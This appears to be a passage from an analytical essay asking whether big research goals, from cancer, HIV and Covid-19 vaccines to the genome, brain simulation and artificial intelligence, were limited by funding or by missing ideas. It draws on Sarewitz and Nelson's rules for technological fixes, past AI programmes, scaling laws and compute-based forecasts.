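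Much of this improvement required no discovery made after 1971. Doctors already had the Pap test, which finds changes in the cervix before they become dangerous, and *Cancer Crusade* describes the remaining difficulty as getting women to take it regularly. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1964 to 11 per cent in 2023, and because smoking causes more than four-fifths of lung cancers, deaths from the disease fell some decades later. The lung cancer death rate has halved since about 1990. Among men, it fell by an average of 4.4 per cent a year between 2012 and 2024, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*.

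Treatment has also improved. The death rate from melanoma barely changed for 25 years, then fell by 5.9 per cent a year from 2013 to 2017, just after doctors gained drugs that help the immune system attack tumours and others that block a mutation common in melanoma. Siegel and colleagues report that 62 per cent of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, now survive for five years, up from 32 per cent in the mid-1990s. Across all cancers, 70 per cent of patients survive for five years, up from half in the mid-1970s.

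Survival figures can mislead, because finding a tumour earlier raises them even if nobody lives longer. Suppose a man will die of prostate cancer at 75 whatever his doctors do. He counts as a five-year survivor if a blood test finds the cancer when he is 68, but not if doctors find it when he is 72. Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, as doctors began using such a test widely, five-year survival for prostate cancer rose from 68 to 97 per cent. Yet the death rate from the disease was more than a quarter higher in 1993 than in 1975.

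The editorial *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Lara and Hershman, 2026) makes a strong case for the value of the money. It cites an estimate that one NCI trial network has added 14.2 million years to patients' lives since 1980, at a cost to the government of $326 per year of life gained. That implies a total of only about $4.6 billion, so the cost estimate must leave out most of what the NCI spent, as well as what drug companies and patients paid.

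### Failure, or the wrong goal?

The war on cancer failed to cure cancer by 1976, and its goal was badly chosen. Doctors in 1971 already recognised nearly a hundred varieties of cancer, and nobody had said how many of them a "cure for cancer" had to cure. A target for the death rate would have been clearly testable, and it would have encouraged funders to support work on smoking and screening as well as laboratory research. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* concludes that cheap, effective screening and preventing common exposures cut deaths the most, although prevention research has been comparatively underfunded.

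Recent goals are more sensible in this respect. In 2022 the United States set out to halve its cancer death rate within 25 years. *Shooting for the Moon* uses a simulation to estimate whether Canada could do something similar by 2050, when it would otherwise expect about 133,000 cancer deaths. Known methods of prevention and screening could avoid about a third of these deaths. Reaching half would require new discoveries to avoid another sixth or so, around 22,000 deaths in that year. A government could therefore pursue about two-thirds of the target with existing knowledge, though it would have to change people's habits as well as spend money.

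The part that depends on discoveries has often produced useful results in unexpected areas. In the 1960s and 1970s the NCI funded a large search for viruses that cause human cancers. It found far fewer than its planners had hoped, but researchers learned how to grow human immune cells in the laboratory and how to detect retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. French and American scientists used those methods in 1983 and 1984 to identify HIV as the cause of AIDS. Without the cancer funding, they would probably have taken longer.

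### Covid-19 vaccines in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set by the mumps vaccine, was about four years.

In May 2020 the American government started Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme that committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. It backed six main vaccines, two made by each of three methods. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and another $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if its vaccine worked. Four of the six vaccines eventually won authorisation in the United States.

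The companies still tested their vaccines in stages, but they started some stages before the previous ones were over. They also built factories and made doses during the trials, with the government bearing most of the risk that a vaccine would fail. Some waiting remained because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines needed two injections three or four weeks apart, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second.

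The trials were quick because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants and took less than four months to record 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight among the vaccinated. If infections had been rarer, the same trial would have taken much longer, whatever the budget.

Warp Speed missed its target of manufacturing 300 million doses by January 2021, when factories had delivered only a fraction of that number. The money had bought the vaccines themselves on time, but scaling up a new process took longer than planned.

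The vaccines also depended on earlier work. After the outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, researchers had learned that the spike protein on the virus's surface was the right target. By 2017 they had found two small changes that hold the spike in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, the shape that the most useful antibodies recognise. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA) to deliver instructions for making this altered spike. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation, and other researchers had spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells.

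This preparation was cheap. Hussain Lalani and colleagues counted $337 million of American public money spent on the relevant research in the 35 years before the pandemic, compared with more than $31 billion afterwards, most of it to buy doses. The preparation also made development faster. In 2003, NIH scientists needed about 20 months to get from the genome of the SARS virus to a first injection in a volunteer, while in 2020 they and Moderna needed just over two months for the Covid-19 vaccine.

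### HIV after four decades

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often misremember this as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial did not begin until 1987, and no vaccine has yet reached the market.

Lack of money is not the main reason there is no HIV vaccine. Governments, charities and companies spent roughly $15 billion on HIV vaccine research between 2000 and 2020, most of it from the NIH. The world spent far more on Covid-19 vaccines, but most of that paid for manufacturing, and nobody had an HIV vaccine worth manufacturing. The table gives results from the main trials that tested whether a vaccine prevents HIV infection.

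| Trial | Result | Infected, vaccine group | Infected, placebo group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, mostly in North America | 2003 | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Step, in the Americas and Australia (men) | 2007 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| RV144, in Thailand | 2009 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| HVTN 505, in the United States | 2013 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Uhambo, in South Africa | 2020 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Imbokodo, in southern Africa | 2021 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

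Only the Thai trial found any sign of protection, with about 31 per cent fewer infections among vaccinated people. There were 51 infections in the vaccinated group and 74 in the other, and two other analyses of the same data were not statistically significant. Uhambo then tested a version adapted to South African strains and found no benefit. In the Step trial, vaccinated men were more likely to catch HIV, especially those who were uncircumcised or already had antibodies to the cold virus that carried the vaccine. Another large trial, Mosaico, stopped in January 2023 because its vaccine was not working.

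These vaccines differed in many ways, but none of them made the body produce antibodies that block a wide range of HIV strains, so running more trials of the same kind in parallel would not have helped much.

Trials reported in 2021 gave researchers better reason to think such antibodies would work. Volunteers received regular infusions of one antibody, which did not significantly reduce infections overall but cut infections with the minority of strains sensitive to it by about 75 per cent. The problem is to get the body to make several such antibodies itself. Vaccine designers are trying to do this with a series of injections. The first activates the rare immune cells capable of developing the antibodies, and later ones guide those cells towards making them. In an early trial the first step worked in 35 of 36 people, and in 2025 researchers reported that they could push the cells further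 using mRNA. They have not yet shown that a complete series protects anyone.

Funding became less secure just as this approach began to show results. In May 2025 the NIH decided not to renew the grants of the two research consortia, at Duke University and Scripps Research, that had led much of the American work. The grants were due to end in 2026.

Meanwhile, drug research has partly reached the same goal. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received injections of the drug lenacapavir every six months caught HIV. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025. The injections must continue for as long as a person is at risk, so the drug is a poor substitute for a lasting vaccine in countries with little money for health care. Still, a funder who mainly wanted to reduce infections could have achieved more by funding drug research than vaccine research.

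### Why HIV is harder

Most people who catch Covid-19 recover because their immune systems clear the virus. Vaccine makers therefore knew that an effective immune response was possible, and they only had to provoke it safely in advance. The immune system almost never clears HIV. Within days of infection, the virus copies its genes into long-lived immune cells, where it can lie dormant for years. An HIV vaccine therefore has to stop the infection almost immediately, whereas a Covid-19 vaccine is valuable even if it only prevents severe illness.

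HIV also changes much faster. Bette Korber and colleagues estimated in 2001 that HIV in one person, six years after infection, was about as diverse as influenza worldwide in a year. Most of the protein that antibodies need to reach is covered by sugars that look like the body's own. Some infected people eventually make antibodies that get past these defences, but usually after years, and too late to clear the virus.

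Finally, HIV infects the immune cells that a vaccine activates, so a stronger immune response is not always better. This may partly explain the result of the Step trial.

Testing HIV vaccines is also slow. The Thai trial followed more than 16,000 people for over three years and recorded 125 infections, fewer than Pfizer's Covid-19 trial recorded in four months. HIV researchers get perhaps two or three clear results in a decade. Some of what they built was useful elsewhere, since the American network that ran many of the Covid-19 vaccine trials grew out of existing HIV networks.

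### A genome and a brain

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. The participating laboratories declared it finished in April 2003, having spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. They had sequenced only about 92 per cent of the genome, because the technology of the time could not handle long repetitive stretches. Another group completed the rest in 2022.

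Fred Sanger had published a reliable method of reading DNA in 1977, and machines that automated it had been on sale since the 1980s. At first, sequencing cost about $10 a letter, so the whole human genome would have cost $30 billion. The planners were counting on the price falling at least tenfold, and it fell roughly a hundredfold. They could follow the price month by month, and they practised on smaller genomes, finishing yeast in 1996 and a worm in 1998. Competition also helped, after the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome faster.

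Many biologists had opposed the project, though few said it was impossible. They mostly complained that it would be dull, that much of the genome was not worth reading, and that it would take money from small laboratories.

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 as one of the European Union's largest research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within a decade. The project aimed to combine what researchers knew about the brain in computer models, and eventually to simulate the whole brain.

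In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission, threatening to boycott the project unless an independent panel reviewed it. Hundreds more soon signed. Their immediate complaint was that the project's leaders had dropped much of the research on cognition from the core plan, but many of them also thought that a large simulation was premature. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and the project replaced the three-person committee that had been running it, which included Markram.

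When the project ended in 2023, it had spent €607 million, two-thirds of it from the EU. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers that imitate networks of neurons, shared research tools and thousands of papers. Doctors in France were testing whether its models of individual patients' brains could help plan epilepsy surgery. But it had not simulated a human brain. The best-known simulation from Markram's separate Swiss project, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 rat neurons, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

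Extra money would have bought the Human Brain Project bigger computers, but these would not have supplied the missing knowledge. Biologists had mapped the connections between a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, yet when the project began they still could not reliably predict the worm's behaviour from the map. Two laboratories can check a genome sequence by reading the same stretch of DNA and comparing their answers, but there was no agreed test for a simulated brain. Nobody could say how closely it had to match a real one, or in which respects, to count as correct.

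The genome project succeeded if we judge it only by its literal goal of sequencing the human genome. Politicians and some of its leaders also promised that it would transform the treatment of most diseases, and progress on that has been much slower and less even. Money could buy the sequence, but the promised cures were a hope about what people would do with it.

### Three rules for technological fixes

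The economist Richard Nelson, who had advised the US Air Force to build several prototypes at once, spent much of his later career studying why progress is so uneven. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, he asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not teach poor children in its cities to read. Nelson thought the popular answer, a lack of political will, was incomplete because nobody had a teaching method that worked as dependably as a rocket. Decades later, in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) observed that how people educate children had improved little, in contrast to the prevention and cure of many diseases.

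*The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how* gives two possible reasons for such gaps: some fields get more and better resources, and some are simply harder. To help policymakers tell these apart, Nelson and the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz published *Three rules for technological fixes* in the journal *Nature* in 2008. A technological fix is a way of solving a social problem with a device or a drug, so that people don't have to change how they behave. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises the conditions under which research is likely to provide one:

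1. The technology largely contains the link between cause and effect. A vaccine does most of the work of preventing a disease, even in a badly run health system.
2. People can judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. The research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination satisfies all three. The teaching of reading satisfies none, because a new scheme depends on the teacher and the school, experts argue about how to measure its benefits, and no method has become a standard that others can build on. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted funders to present such research as a search for fundamental knowledge, with results only in the long term and a significant chance of failure. They did not conclude that governments should stop funding it.

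In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke applied the rules to Covid-19 vaccines and found that they fit well, partly because researchers had been working on mRNA for decades. Sarewitz himself warned against generalizing from that success, calling vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2021.

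The table applies the rules to each programme as it looked when large spending began or the forecast was made. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Programme | Contains cause and effect | Clear test | Existing core | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome, 1990 | yes | yes | yes | reached early, about 92% complete |
| Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | yes | yes, and quick | mostly | reached within a year |
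| HIV vaccine, 1984 | yes, if one could be made | yes, but slow | depends on the definition | not reached |
| Cure for cancer, 1971 | unknown for most cancers | no | for a few cancers | large but uneven gains |
| Simulated human brain, 2013 | no | no | no | not reached |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | yes | yes | no | reached |
| Fusion power, 1976 | yes | yes | an early one | not reached |

The rules work best for the genome and the brain. In each case, all three answers agree, and anyone could have given them at the start. The rules also explain why progress against cancer was uneven. By 1971, chemotherapy already produced long remissions in childhood leukaemia, which gave researchers a core to improve, and most children with the disease now survive. Researchers had no comparable treatment for pancreatic cancer.

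The bomb is an exception to the third rule, because nobody had built a nuclear reactor when the Army took over the work. It is reasonable to argue that physicists had a strong theory, which can substitute for an existing technology. But this argument revises the rule after the event, and people could have said the same of fusion. Sarewitz and Nelson did, however, write their rules for social problems, not weapons.

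HIV exposes a different weakness in the rules, which don't say how broadly to define the existing core. If the core is "vaccines", an HIV vaccine passed all three rules in 1984, and the rules would have encouraged Heckler's optimism. But there was no core if it is defined as "vaccines against viruses that people's bodies almost never clear". It is much easier to choose the right definition once the trials have failed. Nelson (2007), in *How Medical Know-how Progresses*, judged before most of the trials had failed that existing techniques did not seem strong enough to produce an AIDS vaccine. The Thai result briefly made his judgement look too gloomy two years later, but the judgement has held up since. However, he was relying on knowledge of vaccine research that an inexperienced funder would not have had.

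Nelson's explanation is also more exact than the rules. He separates understanding a disease from being able to treat it, and either can advance without the other. Surgeons became far better at treating cataracts with hardly any new knowledge of the eye. Scientists knew the genetic defect behind cystic fibrosis for years without being able to correct it. Nelson regarded Gleevec, a leukaemia drug designed from knowledge of the cancer's cause, as an exception, because most new cancer drugs at the time still came from something close to trial and error. A funder can therefore support research that correctly explains a disease and still not get a treatment.

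The rules also leave out price. In their 2008 article, Sarewitz and Nelson suggested that machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air would satisfy all three. The machines work, and anyone can weigh what they collect. But removing each tonne costs hundreds of dollars, so the largest plants so far are designed to remove at most about half a million tonnes a year, while the world emits nearly 40 billion. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies before a fuller comparison, which seems right.

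### Signs that were visible in advance

One sign that would have helped a funder who knew little science is whether somebody had already achieved a small version of the goal. Geneticists had sequenced the complete DNA of a virus by 1977. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, about four weeks before President Roosevelt approved the full cost of the bomb. By contrast, nobody had convincingly simulated even a worm's brain before Europe committed to simulating a human one.

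Funders can also learn from what critics object to. Opponents of the genome project mainly disputed its value and its effect on other budgets. Marston, Cooper and Spiegelman said that the knowledge needed to cure cancer did not exist, and many of the neuroscientists who signed the 2014 letter thought the same about simulating the brain. Experts can be wrong about what is possible, and these critics had their own budgets to defend. But a funder doesn't have to be an expert to tell whether critics are objecting to a project's cost or saying that nobody knows how to do it.

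A third sign is how soon researchers can learn from a failed attempt. Sequencing laboratories could check their work within days, and the Covid-19 trials took months. An HIV vaccine trial takes years, and showing that a drug prevents cancer may take decades, so a larger budget does less to speed up this research.

On the day of Heckler's forecast, there was already a sign that an HIV vaccine would be hard to make. At the same press conference, she announced a blood test that detected the antibodies infected people make against the virus. For most viruses, such antibodies suggest that a person has recovered and is now protected. But the patients who tested positive for HIV had plenty of them and were dying anyway, so a vaccine that only produced the same antibodies was unlikely to be enough.

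## Forecasting AI: spending limits or missing ideas

Forecasters disagree about whether developers of artificial intelligence need only more chips, electricity and staff, or also a new idea. If they need only those resources, a forecaster can estimate when they will have enough, and extra money will bring that date forward. If they also need an idea, money may help them look for it, but nobody can say when they will find it. Japan and the United States both funded attempts to build machine intelligence in the 1980s, and neither succeeded.

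### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Earlier generations had run on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would use many processors at once to reason by logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carl's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Ann is Carl's grandmother.

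A typical workstation of the time made about 100,000 such inferences a second, and the planners wanted at least 100 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. The project met its speed target. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) reports 150 million inferences a second and calls the software for programming the parallel machines excellent.

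But the engineers built applications only as demonstrations. Feigenbaum and Shrobe explain that the computer manufacturers that had lent staff became disenchanted, because customers saw little they could use and the programming language was outside the mainstream. Ordinary computers had also improved so quickly that few people needed special ones. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported, in a story Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the government would give the software away to anyone who wanted it.

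The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, whose work had influenced the project's choice of programming language, thought the project had met its technological goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. Shapiro (1992) partly blamed the short time left to develop applications, and also thought the people who needed the applications should have developed them. More time and money might have solved both problems.

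They would have done less about a third problem, which the AI pioneer John McCarthy had described nine years earlier in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). McCarthy considered building parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that the Japanese would succeed. But the project's goals also included computers with common sense, which required discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project's institute and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one".

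McCarthy also warned the United States against answering with a project like Apollo. Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan from the start, so they could cut any work that was not part of it. Nobody could predict which AI research would matter, so managers who did the same in AI might cut the work that would have solved the problem. He wanted funders to choose among researchers' own proposals.

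### Strategic Computing

The United States had already begun something closer to Apollo. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, won extra money from Congress partly by pointing to the Japanese threat. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, puts its spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68. DARPA expected better chips to make faster parallel computers possible. Those computers would run better AI software for a driverless Army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders.

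All three products depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Existing systems had around 2,000 rules and applied up to 100 a second. DARPA wanted a general-purpose system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. Producing 475 rules for one well-known medical system had taken 20 person-years, so at that rate 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years.

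| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Parallel computers | 8.6 billion operations a second by 1991, against a target of 1 billion by 1992 |
| Speech recognition | met or exceeded its goals; 94% accuracy on 1,000 words by 1989 |
| General expert system | not achieved |
| Driverless vehicle | cancelled |
| Pilot's assistant | cancelled, after producing some useful parts |
| Naval planning | in use by the late 1980s |

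The vehicle's vision system could distinguish a paved road from the dirt beside it, but shadows, asphalt patches, the low autumn sun and mud tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles interfered with this. Its builders had to give public demonstrations on fixed dates, so they concentrated on passing them. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, and the company that wrote it could not even test it in a parking lot.

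Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, and conclude that DARPA never connected its parts. They contrast it with Apollo, whose components existed or were within reach, while the components of machine intelligence still had to be invented. The review *ARPA and SCI* puts less weight on the managers, because expert systems would not have worked under any of them. That seems the better explanation. Although the parallel computers did have a steadier manager, Stephen Squires, who stayed at DARPA for ten years, private companies selling expert systems ran into the same trouble. Even Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, conceded that the first ones were narrow and brittle.

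John Alic, in *Computer technology*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, thinks it misleading to call the programme a failure, since it had many aims and its results might take decades to appear. DARPA did not get the general machine intelligence it wanted, but one valuable result appeared quickly. The American military used a planning program called DART to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and a DARPA director said that within months it had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

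Money also went to the wrong place. DARPA's networking manager kept his field out until late in the programme. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web at the time with almost no funding.

### Ideas, data or hardware?

The method that later succeeded was the neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by training on examples. Researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, could already train small neural networks in the 1980s. *ARPA and SCI* recounts his explanation for their poor results: the computers were thousands of times too slow, the collections of examples were thousands of times too small, and some details of the method were wrong.

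Hinton's figures are for early successes with neural networks, and the gap for modern language models is far wider. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The computer in the table above would have needed more than a million years, and a thousand of them more than a thousand years. The internet text that GPT-3 learned from also did not exist in 1983, so even a funder who knew the whole method then could not have used it.

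Hardware, data and ideas were therefore missing. The shortage of hardware also made the ideas harder to find, since researchers could not tell whether neural networks failed because the approach was wrong or because their networks were too small. Part of what looked like a fundamental obstacle was a shortage of resources that no budget of the time could have fixed.

### Buying progress with compute

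By 2012 hardware was fast enough for three researchers in Toronto to win an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics chips made for computer games. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a kind of network that can process all the words in a passage at once and so makes good use of parallel chips. Most language models since then have been transformers. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word.

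Developers measure the errors in these predictions with a number called the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. If the loss starts at 3, it falls to 2.67, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 5 to 7 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

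These returns diminish steeply, but they were predictable. A company could train small models, plot the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. In Schwarz's terms, it had a transparent ability to lower the loss. No earlier funder of AI could do this. But nobody ultimately wants a lower loss, and the curve does not show which abilities will come with it.

The first scaling law also led developers to spend badly. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model and only a little for more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow equally. The earlier experiments had used the same training schedule for every model, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed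 a new formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of spending can remove, because even an unlimited model trained on unlimited text could not predict perfectly what a writer will say next.

They tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The table applies the formula to both models, using corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

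| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that nothing can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

By this formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters, and nearly eight times Gopher's compute, to match Chinchilla. A better idea about how to divide compute between model size and data therefore improved performance as much as using nearly eight times the compute would have.

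The constants needed correcting because the software that fitted the original formula had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

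Recent accounts still describe returns as small but regular. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each doubling of model size or training text lowers the loss by only a few per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the slope of this curve can differ between settings, so a scaling law describes a particular setting and is not a universal theorem. Forecasters who extend a scaling law by many powers of ten assume the slope will stay the same.

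### Turning compute into dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charity Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She based several estimates on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs or the total performed by animals' brains during evolution. Then she projected when somebody could afford that much compute.

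In a simplified version with rounded figures, training needs 10^35 operations and a dollar buys 10^17 of them in 2020, so the system would cost $10^18, far more than the world's annual income. If computing prices halve every 2.5 years, and better methods also halve the required compute every 2.5 years, the cost halves every 15 months and reaches $100 billion in about 2049. A buyer willing to pay $1 trillion could have the system about four years sooner.

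Cotra's own median was around 2050, and two years later she brought it forward to around 2040. Such dates move partly because methods have improved faster than she assumed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Using that rate in the simplified version moves the date from 2049 to 2032. It also makes money less important, because at that rate paying ten times as much saves less than two years.

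Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, extended this approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all intellectual tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His central guess was about three years, partly because AI systems would speed up research.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch estimated that by 2030 a company could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed in 2023. It judged that electricity would likely be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips.

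All these forecasts assume that developers can reach the goal with enough compute and steady improvements in method. Cotra assigned a 10 per cent probability to even her highest estimate being too low, and a sceptic would assign a much higher one.

### The case that ideas are missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence however large they become. He thinks an intelligent machine must be able to predict how the world will respond to its actions and use those predictions to plan. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already understand how objects move. LeCun described a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would develop it.

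Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is a more surprising source for this view because he did as much as anyone to show that larger models work. In late 2024 he told an AI conference that the usual way of training on internet text would end, since there is only one internet. A year later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research.

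Sutskever's main evidence was that models learn inefficiently. He imagined two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first, because they can do very well on tests and then make simple mistakes in ordinary work. He also noted that the experiments behind the best ideas were small. The 2012 image network used two graphics chips, and none of the first transformer experiments used more than 64.

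Many researchers also doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025, and 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models. This may have made them more independent than company researchers, but also less familiar with the newest results.

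### What has happened since

Progress did not slow down. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

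These results count against some versions of the missing-ideas view. LeCun used to argue that errors would build up in long answers. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending an answer irrecoverably wrong, only 37 per cent of answers with 1,000 tokens come out right, and almost none with 10,000. But in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That would be impossible if mistakes were irrecoverable, but models now test their work and fix many of their own errors.

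The results don't refute Sutskever or the AAAI respondents so clearly, because developers did more than scale up the methods of 2024. They trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let them reason at length before answering. Sceptics can reasonably count these as some of the missing ideas. If so, well-funded companies have been finding such ideas quickly, and a missing idea doesn't necessarily mean a long delay.

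High scores may also overstate what models can do. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. That was the best result in Anthropic's comparison but well below the model's scores on older tests. The gap fits Sutskever's complaint about ordinary work, although it could also mean that the test is new and hard.

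### What AI companies are short of

Resource constraints are easier to observe because they show up in prices and waiting times. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth.

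AI companies' demand for memory chips has made them so scarce that phones are getting more expensive. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, and expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 per cent in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). High prices will encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but these take years to build. For now, an AI company that pays more for memory mostly gets chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

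Finance may become a limit too. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026 by selling shares to the public, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). But *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If lenders lose confidence, companies could run short of money while the resources they need are still available.

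These shortages show that companies want more compute than they can get, but not that compute is the bottleneck for a particular research goal, because companies also need chips to serve more than a billion users. A company might badly need more hardware to run its current models and still not know how to build the model it wants.

### Do the biggest spenders lead?

The companies that spend the most on compute do not always have the best models, and Meta is the clearest example. It spent about $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, while Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers, and it postponed the largest version. It then paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive came to lead Meta's AI work, and offered some researchers more than $100 million each.

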